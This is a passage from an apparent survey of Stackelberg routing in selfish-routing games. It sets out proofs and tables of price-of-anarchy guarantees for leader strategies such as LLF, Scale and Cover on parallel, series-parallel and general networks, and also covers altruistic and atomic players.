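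That link is also the source of Braess's paradox. Without it, selfish users split evenly between the two outer routes and each has a latency of 1.5. With it, they all travel through both v and w, and each has a latency of 2, so a new link with no delay at all has made everyone slower. Roughgarden cites a theorem, stated by Murchland and proved in detail by Milchtaich, that series-parallel networks are exactly those in which this cannot happen, whatever the latencies and the amount of traffic. (The theorem assumes that every junction lies on some route.)

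For series-parallel networks with arbitrary latencies, Swamy proved that LLF keeps the total latency to at most 1 + 1/α times the optimum. Correa and Stier-Moses proved the same bound independently for their version of the strategy. Swamy's proof uses two facts about flows in these networks:

1. If one flow carries at least as much traffic as another, then there is a route on which the first flow uses every link and has at least as much traffic on each link as the second.
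2. Take any route and mark the links on it that a given flow uses. Then the flow uses some route that contains all the marked links.

We can check both facts by building up the network. In a series combination, we find a suitable route in each part and join them. In a parallel combination, some part receives at least as much of the first flow as of the second, and we look for the first route there. For the second fact, the marked links all lie in one part.

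Neither fact holds in Braess's network. Suppose one flow splits evenly between the outer routes and another sends everything through both v and w. Each outer route has a link on which the even flow carries half a unit and the other flow carries a whole unit, so the first fact fails. The second fails because the even flow uses the first and last links of the route through v and w, but none of its routes contains both.

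The proof uses the same notation as Swamy's proof for parallel links, except that Lg is now the lowest latency in the optimal flow among the routes the leader uses. By the same argument as before, Lg is at most C(o)/α.

**The followers' latency L is at most Lg.** The followers and the unassigned part of the optimal flow, o − s, each carry 1 − α units. By the first fact, o − s uses some route on which it has at least as much traffic as the followers on every link. With the leader's traffic included, no link on this route exceeds its optimal load, so the route is no slower than in the optimal flow. Its latency in the optimal flow is at most Lg, because LLF assigns the slowest routes first. The followers take the quickest routes available, so L ≤ Lg. In the example, this route is the direct link, L is 1.95 and Lg is 2.2.

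**The leader's total delay is at most C(o) + αLg.** A leader route can have followers on some of its links and none on others. Links without followers carry at most their optimal load, so together they add at most C(o) to the leader's total delay. By the second fact, the links with followers all lie on a single route that followers use, whose latency is L, so they add at most Lg to the latency of each unit of leader traffic. In the example, the leader's traffic over the constant link has a latency of 1 there and 1.37 on the common link, and 1.37 is below L.

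The followers' total delay is at most (1 − α)Lg, so

C(s + t) ≤ C(o) + αLg + (1 − α)Lg = C(o) + Lg ≤ (1 + 1/α)C(o)

The term αLg comes from allowing routes with several links. When the leader controls half of the traffic, this term raises the guarantee from 2 to 3. The guarantee is certainly too high when α is close to 1, since it never falls below 2, even though a leader who controls all of the traffic can impose the optimum. But no strategy can guarantee less than 1/α on all series-parallel networks, because these include networks of parallel links.

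Correa and Stier-Moses also show that on these networks a leader never increases the followers' latency, even with a bad strategy. By the first fact, at least one route that selfish traffic would use without a leader has no link that carries more traffic when the leader is present. The followers can take this route, so their latency cannot rise. If the leader uses LLF, the total latency of all traffic is at most the total latency of the selfish equilibrium plus that of the optimum.

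### Why a leader might do harm

On other networks a leader can make the followers much worse off. Correa and Stier-Moses give an example with k links of latency x/α, where connections without delay let traffic use a single link or pass through all of them in turn. Selfish users spread evenly over the k links and have a latency of 1/(kα). If the leader sends its α units through all the links in turn, each link has a latency of at least 1. With a hundred links and a leader who controls a tenth of the traffic, the followers' latency rises from 0.1 to 1.09, and the leader's own traffic has a latency of 109.

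The middle link in Braess's network is meant to reduce total latency, but selfish users' route choices increase it. Even a sensible leader strategy such as LLF or Scale may therefore not be safe on every network. Swamy, and independently Correa and Stier-Moses, proved that any opt-restricted strategy is safe in the limited sense that its worst-case guarantee for a class of latencies is no worse than the guarantee without a leader.

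The proof extends the short proof of the 4/3 bound. Fix every latency at its value in the induced flow. The followers are on the quickest routes, so at these fixed latencies no other way of routing their 1 − α units has a lower total. This condition is known as a variational inequality. One of the other ways is o − s. It is a valid flow because the leader never exceeds an optimal load, so nothing in o − s is negative. Adding the leader's own delay to both sides gives

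C(s + t) ≤ sum of oₑℓₑ(sₑ + tₑ) over all links e

The right side combines the optimal loads with the latencies of the induced flow. As in the earlier proof, it exceeds C(o) by at most a fixed fraction of C(s + t), which is a quarter for linear latencies and 1 − 1/ρ for a class with price of anarchy ρ. Rearranging gives C(s + t) ≤ ρC(o).

The result concerns the worst case over a class, so it does not rule out that an opt-restricted leader raises the total latency on a particular network, as long as the total stays within ρ times the optimum. A manager can check this by computing that network's equilibria with and without the leader.

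### LLF on parallel links with moderate latencies

The same inequality leads to a better guarantee for parallel links when the latencies belong to a class with a finite price of anarchy ρ. Swamy proved that LLF then keeps the total latency to at most

α + (1 − α)ρ

times the optimum. This is a straight line from ρ, when the leader controls nothing, to 1, when it controls everything.

The proof divides the optimal total delay C(o) into A, the delay of the traffic that the leader takes over, and B, the delay of the rest. LLF takes over the slowest traffic, so A is at least αC(o). On parallel links, none of the leader's traffic is slower than in the optimal flow, so the leader's delay is at most A. The followers play an ordinary routing game in which each latency function already includes the leader's load. In this game, o − s is a possible flow with total delay B. Adding a fixed load to a link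 does not raise the price of anarchy, so the followers' delay is at most ρB. The total delay is therefore at most A + ρB. For a given C(o), this sum is largest when A = αC(o), which gives the bound.

When the leader controls a fraction α < 1 of the traffic, the new bound is below 1/α exactly when α is less than 1/(ρ − 1). This always holds if ρ is at most 2, as it is for polynomials up to degree 3. For polynomials of degree 4, where ρ is 2.151, the new bound is lower until the leader controls 87 per cent of the traffic. For simple queues loaded to at most 99 per cent of the smallest capacity, where ρ is 5.5, it is lower only up to 22 per cent.

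Roughgarden's bound for linear latencies, 4/(3 + α), is slightly stronger than this one, but his proof works only for linear functions. Swamy's proof applies to every class of latency functions and shows that, on parallel links, any amount of control improves the guarantee, though a small amount improves it very little. If the leader controls 1 per cent of the traffic, the guarantee for linear latencies falls from 1.333 to 1.330.

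### Scale on any network

LLF is the natural choice on parallel links, where the leader can keep followers off a link by filling it. In a general network, the known guarantees favour Scale, which sends α times the optimal flow over every link. For linear latencies, Swamy's bound for LLF on general networks works out no better than 4/3 until the leader controls more than three quarters of the traffic. Scale improves on 4/3 with any amount of control. Karakostas and Kolliopoulos proved in 2006 that, for linear latencies and any number of origins and destinations, it keeps the total latency to at most

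(1 + √(1 − α))² / [2(1 + √(1 − α)) − 1]

times the optimum. Their proof relies on elaborate machinery that Georgia Perakis had developed for more general cost functions. Bonifaci and colleagues later found a much simpler one.

They start from the inequality for opt-restricted strategies and estimate it link by link. Let o be a link's optimal load and x its load in the induced flow. The aim is to find numbers λ and ω such that every link satisfies

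oℓ(x) ≤ λ · oℓ(o) + ω · xℓ(x)

Summing over all links gives C(s + t) ≤ λC(o) + ωC(s + t), so the ratio of the two costs is at most λ/(1 − ω). The old proof of the 4/3 bound is the case λ = 1 and ω = 1/4. A smaller λ would lower this bound, provided ω does not have to rise too much. Without a leader, ω would have to rise without limit, since selfish users may put almost no flow on a link that the optimal flow uses heavily. A Scale leader puts αo on every link, so x is never below αo.

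If x lies between αo and o, then ℓ(o) is at least ℓ(x), and the left side exceeds λoℓ(o) by at most (1 − λ)oℓ(x). Since o is at most x/α, the inequality holds with ω = (1 − λ)/α.

If x is greater than o, then o = μx for some μ at most 1. A linear latency satisfies ℓ(μx) ≥ μℓ(x), so the inequality holds as long as ω is at least μ − λμ². This expression is never more than 1/(4λ).

The best λ makes the two requirements on ω equal. This happens at λ = (1 + √(1 − α))/2, and substituting this value gives the formula. When the leader controls half of the traffic, λ is 0.854, ω is 0.293 and the bound is 1.207. The argument uses only one property of linear functions, ℓ(μx) ≥ μℓ(x). Concave latencies also have this property, so the bound covers them as long as xℓ(x) is convex.

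Bonifaci and colleagues also show that the analysis of Scale cannot be improved when α is 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 or any other number of the form 1 − 1/k². For α = 3/4, their network has three links with latency x. Each of three direct routes uses one of these links and has fixed delays that add up to 1. Another route runs through all three links in turn and has no fixed delay. The optimal flow sends a third of the traffic over each direct route, where the latency is 4/3. A Scale leader puts a quarter of a unit on each direct route, and the followers send their quarter through all three links. Every link then carries half a unit, every route has latency 3/2, and the total latency is 1.125 times the optimum, the most the formula allows. Since all routes are equally slow, selfish users would have produced the same flow on their own, so the leader gains nothing by controlling three quarters of the traffic.

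For a leader with half of the traffic and linear latencies, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Strategy and network | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| No leader, any network | 1.333 |
| Scale, any network | 1.207 |
| LLF, parallel links, bound for any class | 1.167 |
| LLF, parallel links, bound for linear latencies | 1.143 |

When latencies are linear, no strategy can guarantee less than 4/(3 + α), even on two links. Scale's guarantee is never more than 6 per cent above this figure, so a manager gives up fairly little by using it on a complicated network.

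Bonifaci and colleagues go further and wrongly conclude that, for these latencies, Scale always comes within a factor of 1.12 of the best leader strategy for the same network. They divide Scale's worst ratio by the best strategy's ratio on Braess's network, but the two ratios can come from different networks. On two links with latencies 1 and (3/2)x, a Scale leader with half of the traffic has a total latency of 1, while LLF achieves 7/8, so Scale is 14 per cent worse.

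### Steeper latencies

The method also works for polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. If the degree is at most d, then ℓ(μx) ≥ μᵈℓ(x) for μ up to 1, and the same balancing of two requirements leads to a guarantee for Scale of

[(d + 1)z − αd] / [(d + 1)z − d]

where z is the solution of zᵈ⁺¹ − (d + 1)z + αd = 0 that is at least 1. For d = 1 the solution is z = 1 + √(1 − α), which gives the linear bound again. Swamy had already derived guarantees for Scale with polynomial latencies, but these are weaker. For linear latencies and half of the traffic, for example, his formula gives 1.281 instead of 1.207. Bonifaci and colleagues generalised their network of direct and winding routes to higher degrees and found that their bounds are almost tight, with a small gap when α is small.

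| Degree of latencies | No leader, any network | Scale with α = 1/2, any network | LLF with α = 1/2, parallel links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 1.207 | 1.167 |
| 2 | 1.626 | 1.385 | 1.313 |
| 3 | 1.896 | 1.547 | 1.448 |
| 4 | 2.151 | 1.699 | 1.575 |

Roads are usually modelled with latency polynomials of degree 4. For these, an authority that directs half of the drivers on every journey in proportion to the optimal flow can lower the guarantee from 2.151 to 1.699. Scale suits such an authority because it is a weak strategy, meaning that it controls the same fraction of the traffic on every journey. The proof works unchanged for many origin-destination pairs because the unassigned part of the optimal flow, (1 − α)o, has the right amount of traffic for each pair. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (Kolarich and Mehr, 2022) adapts the method to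 roads on which automated cars take up less space than other cars.

For any fixed α below 1, the guarantee for Scale still grows without limit as the degree rises. When the leader controls half of the traffic, the guarantee first exceeds 2 at degree 7.

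## 2008 to 2010: networks in which no leader strategy is enough

In 2008 Bonifaci and colleagues answered Roughgarden's question by showing that no guarantee holds on all networks. For any fraction α below 1 and any number M, there is a network with one origin and one destination on which every strategy of a leader who controls a fraction α of the traffic results in a total latency at least M times the optimum.

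### A chain of blocks

The construction is easier to follow with several origins and destinations. The network is a chain of k blocks. Long-distance users travel the whole chain and have to cross a single shared link in each block. Each block also has local users, who travel only from the block's own origin to its own destination and can take either the shared link or a private link with a constant latency of 1. All other links have zero latency.

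The total traffic is one unit. Long-distance users make up (1 − α)/2 of it, and local users make up the other (1 + α)/2, in equal amounts per block. A shared link has no latency while its load is at most (1 − α)/2, which is exactly the long-distance traffic. Above that load its latency rises in a straight line, and it reaches 1 when all of the block's local users are on the link as well. (The proof replaces the corner in this function with a smooth curve.)

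If all local users take their private links, the long-distance users have no delay and the total latency is (1 + α)/2, so the optimum is less than 1. Selfish local users all take the shared link instead, because it is quicker than the private link until every local user in the block is on it. Each of them gains little or nothing, but the long-distance users now have a latency of 1 in every block, or k in total.

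The leader cannot help by taking over long-distance traffic, which has only one route. It can only hold local users on their private links. If it does this with a certain fraction of a block's local users, the latency of that block's shared link falls from 1 by the same fraction. To clear all the shared links it would need all the local traffic, (1 + α)/2, which is more than α. Its α units are enough for a fraction 2α/(1 + α) of the blocks. However the leader distributes them, the latencies of the shared links add up to at least

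k(1 − α)/(1 + α)

Since (1 − α)/2 units of long-distance traffic incur this delay and the optimum is at most (1 + α)/2, the ratio of the two costs is at least k(1 − α)²/(1 + α)². A long enough chain makes the ratio arbitrarily large.

### Half of the traffic

If α = 1/2, a quarter of the traffic is long-distance and three quarters is local. The leader's half unit covers two thirds of the blocks, which leaves the long-distance users with a latency of k/3. They contribute k/12 to the total latency, and the optimum is 3/4, so the ratio is at least k/9.

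The leader does best by spreading its traffic evenly, so that two thirds of the local users in every block take the private link. For chains of three or more blocks, the exact ratio is (k + 7)/9, which approaches k/9 in relative terms as the chain grows.

| Blocks | Ratio without a leader | Ratio with the best leader strategy, α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 34 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 334 | 112 |

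The leader removes about two thirds of the total latency on the longer chains, but the ratio still grows in proportion to k.

On the two parallel links that make the bound of 1/α tight, a leader with slightly more traffic than the worst case assumes can do much better. A small increase helps less on the chain. If we build the chain for α = 1/2 and give the leader 60 per cent of the traffic, the ratio is still at least k/15, and the leader needs 75 per cent to reach the optimum. But when the leader controls a large share, the chain must be very long to force a high ratio. At 90 per cent control the lower bound is k/361, so forcing a ratio of 10 takes more than 3,000 blocks.

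The shared links also become steeper as the chain grows, because their latency must rise from 0 to 1 over the local traffic of a single block. The theorem is therefore consistent with the guarantees for polynomials of a fixed degree, which hold on networks of any size.

### One origin and one destination

Bonifaci and colleagues then add a common origin, with an entry link to each old origin, and a common destination, with an exit link from each old destination. All users now make the same journey and can choose any entry link and any exit link, so the construction must ensure that they divide as before.

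If each entry and exit link had a hard capacity equal to the old demand, the capacities would add up to exactly the total traffic, so every link would have to be full. The model has no capacities, but a latency function can imitate one. It stays at zero up to the old demand and then rises so steeply that an excess of τ units, for some tiny τ, produces a latency of M/τ.

If the load on an entry link exceeds its old demand by τ or more, at least τ units of traffic have a latency of at least M/τ. They add at least M to the total latency, while the optimum is below 1, so the leader's strategy fails. Otherwise, every entry link carries almost exactly its old demand, because a large shortfall on one would require an excess on another.

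Some users may enter as local traffic and leave as long-distance traffic, or the reverse. The resulting mismatch can grow along the chain by at most about τ per block. If τ is small enough, on the order of 1/k³, each shared link still carries nearly the old amount of through traffic, plus the local traffic that is not on the private link. Followers on a private link do not help, since they use it only if the shared link has a latency of at least 1. We can add up the cost link by link without knowing which users are on each link, so the earlier calculation holds with a small error.

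This network has 4k + 4 junctions, so the ratio can grow in proportion to the size of the network. All its links are one-way. The version with several origins and destinations also works with two-way links, but Bonifaci and colleagues left open whether the version with one origin and one destination does.

### An escape that parallel links offer

Swamy's proof of the 1/α bound depends on the fact that followers on parallel links can always move to a quicker link that carries less than its optimal load.

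In the chain with α = 1/2, an LLF leader takes over local traffic, which has a latency of 1 in the optimal flow. The long-distance followers still end up with a latency of k/3. The private links are below their optimal load, but they do not lead where the long-distance users want to go. In the version with a single origin and destination, the private links do lead there, but only through entry and exit links that are already full.

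The delay that local users cause also accumulates across blocks. A local user who switches to the shared link saves at most 1 and adds to the delay in only one block, but the long-distance users incur the delay of every block. On parallel links, a user's latency comes from a single link, so delays cannot accumulate this way.

In *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, Cheng and Jiang (2026) place the theorem among several results in which networks containing Braess-like structures behave much worse than series-parallel ones. They add a case in which drivers accept any route that is at most a small fraction ε slower than the quickest. With polynomial latencies of a fixed degree, this tolerance can change total latency by a fraction of order √ε on general networks, but by at most order ε on series-parallel networks whose routes have a limited number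 of links.

### Small networks still have a guarantee

The chain has to grow for the ratio to grow. Bonifaci and colleagues show that this is unavoidable, because for a fixed α the size of the network limits the cost of LLF, however steep the latencies are. With one origin, one destination, n junctions and m links, LLF costs at most

(n − 1)(m + 1/α)

times the optimum. Braess's network has four junctions and five links, so a leader with half of the traffic can always keep the total latency there within 21 times the optimum. In the worst example that Roughgarden found on this network, the ratio is 2.5.

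The proof follows Swamy's but also uses Roughgarden's result that the latency of selfish users is at most n − 1 times the smallest maximum latency that any routing of those users could achieve. Let Lg again be the lowest latency in the optimal flow among the routes that the leader uses. The followers could use the unassigned part of the optimal flow, in which nobody has a latency above Lg, so their equilibrium latency L is at most (n − 1)Lg. As before, Lg is at most C(o)/α.

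The followers' total delay is therefore at most (n − 1)(1 − α)C(o)/α. The leader's traffic on links without followers has total delay at most C(o). On each link with followers, the latency is at most L, so the leader's traffic there has total delay at most αL ≤ (n − 1)C(o). There are at most m such links, and adding these amounts gives the bound.

The bound is probably far too high for most networks. For the single-origin, single-destination chain of 100 blocks with α = 1/2, the bound is about 284,000, but the construction forces a ratio of only about 11. For networks with several origins and destinations, the known bound grows exponentially with network size.

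### Comparison with a larger demand

Since no fixed factor works for the same demand, Bonifaci and colleagues compare the leader's result with the optimal flow for a larger demand. Roughgarden and Tardos had done this for selfish users without a leader, where doubling the demand is enough. With a leader, a factor of

1 + √(1 − α)

is enough, on every network and for all latencies in the model.

The strategy is a variant of Scale. The leader computes the optimal flow p for z times the actual demand, where z is greater than 1, and sends a fraction α/z of p over every link. This adds up to the leader's share of the actual traffic. Let f be the induced flow.

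1. Fix all latencies at their values under f. The followers are on the quickest routes, so they would not have a lower total delay if they used (1 − α)/z times p instead. Adding the leader's own α/z times p gives zC(f) ≤ sum of pₑℓₑ(fₑ) over all links e.
2. On a link where fₑ is at least pₑ, the term pₑℓₑ(fₑ) is at most fₑℓₑ(fₑ).
3. On any other link, the leader has already placed αpₑ/z, so pₑ exceeds fₑ by at most (1 − α/z)pₑ. The latency ℓₑ(fₑ) is at most ℓₑ(pₑ). The term is therefore at most fₑℓₑ(fₑ) + (1 − α/z)pₑℓₑ(pₑ).

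Adding up over all links gives zC(f) ≤ C(f) + (1 − α/z)C(p), and so

C(f) ≤ (1 − α/z)/(z − 1) · C(p)

The factor in front of C(p) equals 1 when z² − 2z + α = 0, which gives z = 1 + √(1 − α).

| Fraction controlled, α | Demand multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 |

A leader with a small share of the traffic achieves little by this measure, since controlling 10 per cent lowers the factor only from 2 to 1.95.

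The chain of 100 blocks shows how this guarantee can hold where the others fail. With α = 1/2, the strategy has a total latency of about 13, while the optimum is 0.75. But the optimal flow for 1.71 times the demand has a total latency of about 1,000, because the additional long-distance traffic has to cross all the steep shared links. The guarantee is easy to meet on a network that could not cope with more traffic, and meeting it there is little evidence of how well the leader is doing.

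This guarantee is more informative for someone who can enlarge the network. For simple queues with latency 1/(u − x), Bonifaci and colleagues translate extra demand into extra capacity. If an internet provider routes half of its traffic by ordinary Scale and multiplies every link's capacity by 1.71, the total latency is at most what full central control would achieve with the old capacities. For the same guarantee, the provider would have to double the capacities if it controlled no traffic, or increase them by 50 per cent if it controlled three quarters of it.

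### A little altruism in everyone

A leader controls some users completely and the others not at all. Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, studied the opposite case, in which every user cares a little about the delay of others. A user with altruism β compares routes by adding up

ℓ(x) + βxℓ′(x)

over their links. With β = 0 the user is selfish. With β = 1 the user counts the full marginal cost, and if everyone does so, the equilibrium is optimal. Chen and Kempe proved that if all users have altruism of at least β > 0, the total latency is at most 1/β times the optimum, on any network and with any number of origins and destinations. They assume, as usual, that xℓ(x) is convex.

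Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, give a very short proof for users who all have the same β. The equilibrium minimises a function Φ, the sum over all links of the integral of ℓ(x) + βxℓ′(x) from zero to the link's load. If we replaced β with 1, the integrals would add up to the total latency C. Since β lies between 0 and 1, Φ is never more than C and never less than βC. For the equilibrium f and the optimal flow o, this gives

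βC(f) ≤ Φ(f) ≤ Φ(o) ≤ C(o)

and dividing by β completes the proof.

Very little altruism is enough to make the flow optimal on the chain of 100 blocks built for α = 1/2. Once any local user takes a shared link, a further local user who joins it saves at most 1 but adds delay for the long-distance traffic at a rate of at least 33. A local user with β above 0.03 counts this harm as more than 1 and stays on the private link. If all users have such a β, the flow is optimal, whereas a leader who controls half of the traffic cannot get below 12 times the optimum.

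Leader control and universal altruism differ in their effect on the blocks that the leader does not cover. Selfish users there ignore the harm they do, however large, even if the leader succeeds elsewhere. Slightly altruistic users give that harm a small weight, so they avoid a choice when its weighted harm exceeds their own saving. Universal altruism therefore prevents the most damaging choices wherever they arise, without anyone having to know in advance where that will be.

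The guarantee disappears if some of the users are entirely selfish, however altruistic the others are. A leader who controlled the others' traffic could choose the same routes for it, so the theorem of Bonifaci and colleagues applies here too.

On parallel links, by contrast, average altruism is enough. If the average is β and latencies are convex, the total latency is at most 1/β times the optimum, even if some users are selfish. With a fraction α of full altruists and no altruism in the rest, this gives Roughgarden's 1/α again. For a class of convex latencies with price of anarchy ρ, Chen and colleagues also obtain a sharper guarantee for a leader on parallel links:

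1 / [α + (1 − α)/ρ]

For linear latencies this equals Roughgarden's 4/(3 + α). For polynomials of degree 4 and a leader with half of the traffic, it is 1.37, compared with 1.575 from Swamy's bound for LLF. The proof shows that a strategy this good exists but gives no method for finding it. For a given average level of altruism, their bound is lowest when all users are equally altruistic and highest when each user is either fully altruistic or fully selfish.

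Altruists can even make matters worse. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, compares a mixture of full altruists and selfish users with a population in which everyone is selfish. He allows the two groups to have different sets of routes. Three parallel links are enough to cause harm:

- a link with constant latency 0.99, open only to the first half of the users
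- a link with latency x, open to everyone
- a link with constant latency 0.5, open only to the second half

If everyone is selfish, the first half of the users takes the middle link, the second half takes the last one, and all have a latency of 0.5. If the first half is instead fully altruistic, it leaves the middle link for the link with latency 0.99, because the middle link has a marginal cost of 1 at a load of 0.5. The selfish users then move to the middle link, which would otherwise be quicker than their own. The altruists' latency almost doubles, the selfish users' latency stays at 0.5, and the total latency rises from 0.5 to 0.745.

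Brown proves that on series-parallel networks with linear latencies the increase can reach 50 per cent, more than one would expect from the price of anarchy of 4/3. The worst case occurs when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic. A leader controlling the same half can always avoid this increase by sending its users where they would have gone if selfish.

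## From 2007: followers of finite size and leaders with aims of their own

Most of the guarantees since 2001 assume that each follower is negligibly small and that the leader wants to minimize everyone's total latency. The first assumption fails for a computing job that fills a tenth of a machine, and the second fails for a company that routes its own traffic first for its own benefit. From 2007, researchers worked out which guarantees still hold without these assumptions.

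### Players who cannot split their load

Fotakis (2007), in *Stackelberg Strategies for Atomic Congestion Games*, studied players who each carry one indivisible unit of load. A player who switches to a link with load x adds to that load, so it has to consider the link's latency at x + 1. An equilibrium always exists, but different equilibria can now have different total latencies.

Suppose two players share two links, one with constant latency 2 and the other with latency x when x players use it. If both use the second link, each has latency 2 and neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium with total latency 4. Using different links is also an equilibrium, with total latency 3, because the player on the constant link would still have latency 2 after moving. A guarantee must therefore cover the worst equilibrium the followers might reach. A leader who controls one player can rule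 out the bad equilibrium by putting that player on the constant link, since the follower then prefers the other link.

The damage can be greater when routes have several links. In the next example, three players choose between a short and a long route, and the latency of every link equals its load.

| Player | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A₁, B₁ | A₂, A₃, B₂ |
| 2 | A₂, B₂ | A₁, A₃, B₃ |
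| 3 | A₃, B₃ | A₁, A₂, B₁ |

If all players take their short routes, each has latency 2 and the total is 6, the optimum. If all take their long routes, each A link carries two players and each B link carries one, so each player has latency 5 and the total is 15. A player who switched to its short route would be the third on its A link and the second on its B link, so its latency would still be 5. Both assignments are equilibria. In 2005 Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, and independently Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, proved that the price of anarchy for such players with linear latencies is 5/2, compared with 4/3 for negligibly small users.

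A leader who controls one of the three players and puts it on its short route avoids all of this loss. If both followers were on their long routes, one could cut its latency from 5 to 3 by switching, and the other could then cut its own from 6 to 2.

### LLF and Scale with whole players

The leader now controls whole players, and α is the fraction it controls. LLF takes over the players with the highest latencies in an optimal assignment and gives them their optimal routes. Scale would often have to place a fraction of a player on a link, so Fotakis instead has the leader pick αn of the n players uniformly at random and give them their optimal routes. The guarantee for this strategy bounds the expected total latency.

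Fotakis's results for linear latencies hold for all congestion games, in which each player chooses one of several permitted sets of links, whether or not these form routes in a network. Let link e have latency aₑx + bₑ, and let it carry fₑ players in the induced assignment, oₑ in the optimal one and sₑ of the leader's players. A follower who switched to its optimal route would raise the load of each link there by at most one. Since no follower gains by this, adding up all latencies gives

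C(f) ≤ sum of [oₑ(aₑfₑ + bₑ) + aₑ(oₑ − sₑ)] over all links e

For negligibly small followers, the same argument gives the inequality without the term aₑ(oₑ − sₑ), the latency that followers would add for themselves by switching. Fotakis bounds the right side link by link, using the fact that loads are whole numbers. Under LLF, the leader's players account for at least a fraction α of the optimal cost, which leads to a guarantee of (20 − 11α)/8. He also gives a second bound, which is lower for large α, and a family of games in which the cost under LLF is almost 5(2 − α)/(4 + α) times the optimum.

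These games show a weakness of LLF. In the optimal assignment, some players each have a link to themselves, with latency 5 (in suitable units), and the others have latency 4. LLF controls the players with latency 5, who do no harm, and leaves the others to reach their worst equilibrium, where their latency is 10. They would not gain by joining one of the leader's players, because the latency of that link would double to 10.

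Bilò and Vinci (2015), in *On Stackelberg Strategies in Affine Congestion Games*, closed the gap for LLF. Fotakis's bound of (20 − 11α)/8 is exact up to α = 4/7, and above that the exact value is

[4 − 3α + √(4α − 3α²)] / 2

For the randomised Scale, Fotakis proved an upper bound of (5 − 3α)/2 for α up to 5/6, and (5 − 4α)/(3 − 2α) above that. Bilò and Vinci improved the bound only for α above 5/6. At 90 per cent control, for example, they lowered it from 1.167 to 1.156.

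| Fraction controlled, α | LLF, exact | Scale, upper bound | LLF on parallel links, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.333 |
| 25% | 2.156 | 2.125 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.813 | 1.75 | 1.167 |
| 75% | 1.448 | 1.375 | 1.083 |
| 90% | 1.191 | 1.156 | 1.033 |

Scale has the better guarantee at every level of partial control, but only on average over its random choices. No strategy that puts players on their optimal routes can do much better when α is small. Fotakis proved a lower bound of (5 − 5α + 2α²)/2 for all such strategies when α is below 1/2, including those that choose players at random. The bound is 1.94 when the leader controls a quarter of the players.

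On parallel links, LLF's general guarantees still hold when players have finite size. Fotakis proved that LLF's total latency is at most 1/α times the optimum for arbitrary nondecreasing latencies, and at most α + (1 − α)ρ times the optimum for a class with price of anarchy ρ. The proof follows Swamy's except for one step. If a follower had a latency above Lg, the lowest optimal latency among the links that the leader uses, some other link would be at least one player short of its optimal load. The follower could then lower its latency to at most Lg by moving there. This step requires players of equal size, since a larger player might push that link above its optimal load.

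### A few controlled players on every link

Fotakis notes that the price of anarchy can remain 5/2 however many players there are per link on average, because some links may still carry very few, and there one player's own effect on latency can matter. He therefore proposed a third strategy, Cover, for a leader that controls at least as many players as there are links. If the leader controls at least λ times as many players as there are links, for some whole number λ, it puts at least λ of them on each link, or the link's full optimal load if that is smaller.

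The followers' extra term is then small, because oₑ − sₑ is at most oₑ²/(4λ). For any ν above zero, fₑoₑ is at most νfₑ² + oₑ²/(4ν), as in the short proof of the 4/3 bound. Choosing ν so that 1/(4ν) + 1/(4λ) = 1 gives C(f) ≤ νC(f) + C(o), and therefore

C(f) ≤ (4λ − 1)/(3λ − 1) · C(o)

Bilò and Vinci proved that this bound is exact. It is 1.5 for λ = 1 and 1.357 for λ = 5, and approaches 4/3 as λ grows. In a game with 100 links and 10,000 players, a leader with 1 per cent of the players can lower the guarantee from 2.5 to 1.5, while LLF with the same control guarantees only 2.486. Cover is more useful for networks with many players per link, because the leader needs a minimum number of players on each link rather than a large share of the traffic.

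### Followers who split their traffic

A large follower may also be able to split its traffic, like the users in the 1997 model of Korilis, Lazar and Orda. *Stackelberg Strategies and Collusion in Network Games with Splittable Flow* (Harks, 2010) studied such followers with more general latencies. On parallel links, LLF's guarantee of 1/α also holds for these followers. Earlier work had shown that total latency on such links never rises when tiny users merge into larger players.

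In the 1997 model, whose parallel links are simple queues, the leader can always enforce the optimum against a single follower. Harks extended this result to all latencies for which xℓ(x) is convex. The leader first fills links with constant latency. On the other links that the follower uses, it carries a load of D/ℓ′(o), with the same D on each, which makes the follower's marginal costs equal at the optimal loads. The leader never puts more than the optimal load on a link. (Harks's formula omits this last limit for links with rising latency, but the strategy needs it.)

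Suppose one unit of traffic is split between two links with latencies 1 and 2x, and the leader controls half of it. If the rest belongs to tiny followers, the leader cannot reduce the total delay. If it belongs to a single follower, the leader sends all its own traffic over the constant link. The follower then minimises its own total delay by putting a quarter of a unit on each link, which produces the optimal flow.

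On general networks with one follower, Harks proved that Scale costs at most 1 + α times the optimum:

1. The follower could complete the optimal flow at a cost of (1 − α)C(o), so its best reply costs no more than this.
2. On links where the follower adds at most (1 − α)o, the total load is at most optimal. The leader's delay on all these links is therefore at most αC(o).
3. On the other links, the leader's load is less than α/(1 − α) times the follower's. Its delay there is at most the same multiple of the follower's total delay, which is again at most αC(o).

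The guarantee weakens as the leader's share grows, since a lone follower with all of the traffic would choose the optimal flow anyway. Without a leader, the price of anarchy on general networks with arbitrary latencies can be infinite even with only two players who split their traffic. For linear latencies and any number of followers, Harks's guarantee for Scale falls from 1.5 when the leader controls no traffic to 1.32 when it controls half and 1 when it controls all. With tiny followers, a guarantee of 1.207 is possible when the leader controls half. For arbitrary latencies, a leader can guarantee a ratio that depends only on α against one follower but not against infinitely many. Harks left open whether this is possible against a fixed number of followers greater than one.

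### The most loaded machine

The operator of a computing centre may care more about when the last machine finishes than about total latency. *Stackelberg Strategies for Weighted Load Balancing Games* (Stein and Tamir, 2022) studies indivisible jobs of different sizes on m identical machines, where a job's cost is the total load of its machine. The leader wants to minimise the highest load and may choose which jobs to control, up to a fraction α of the total size. Without a leader, the highest load in an equilibrium can be as much as 2 − 2/(m + 1) times the lowest achievable.

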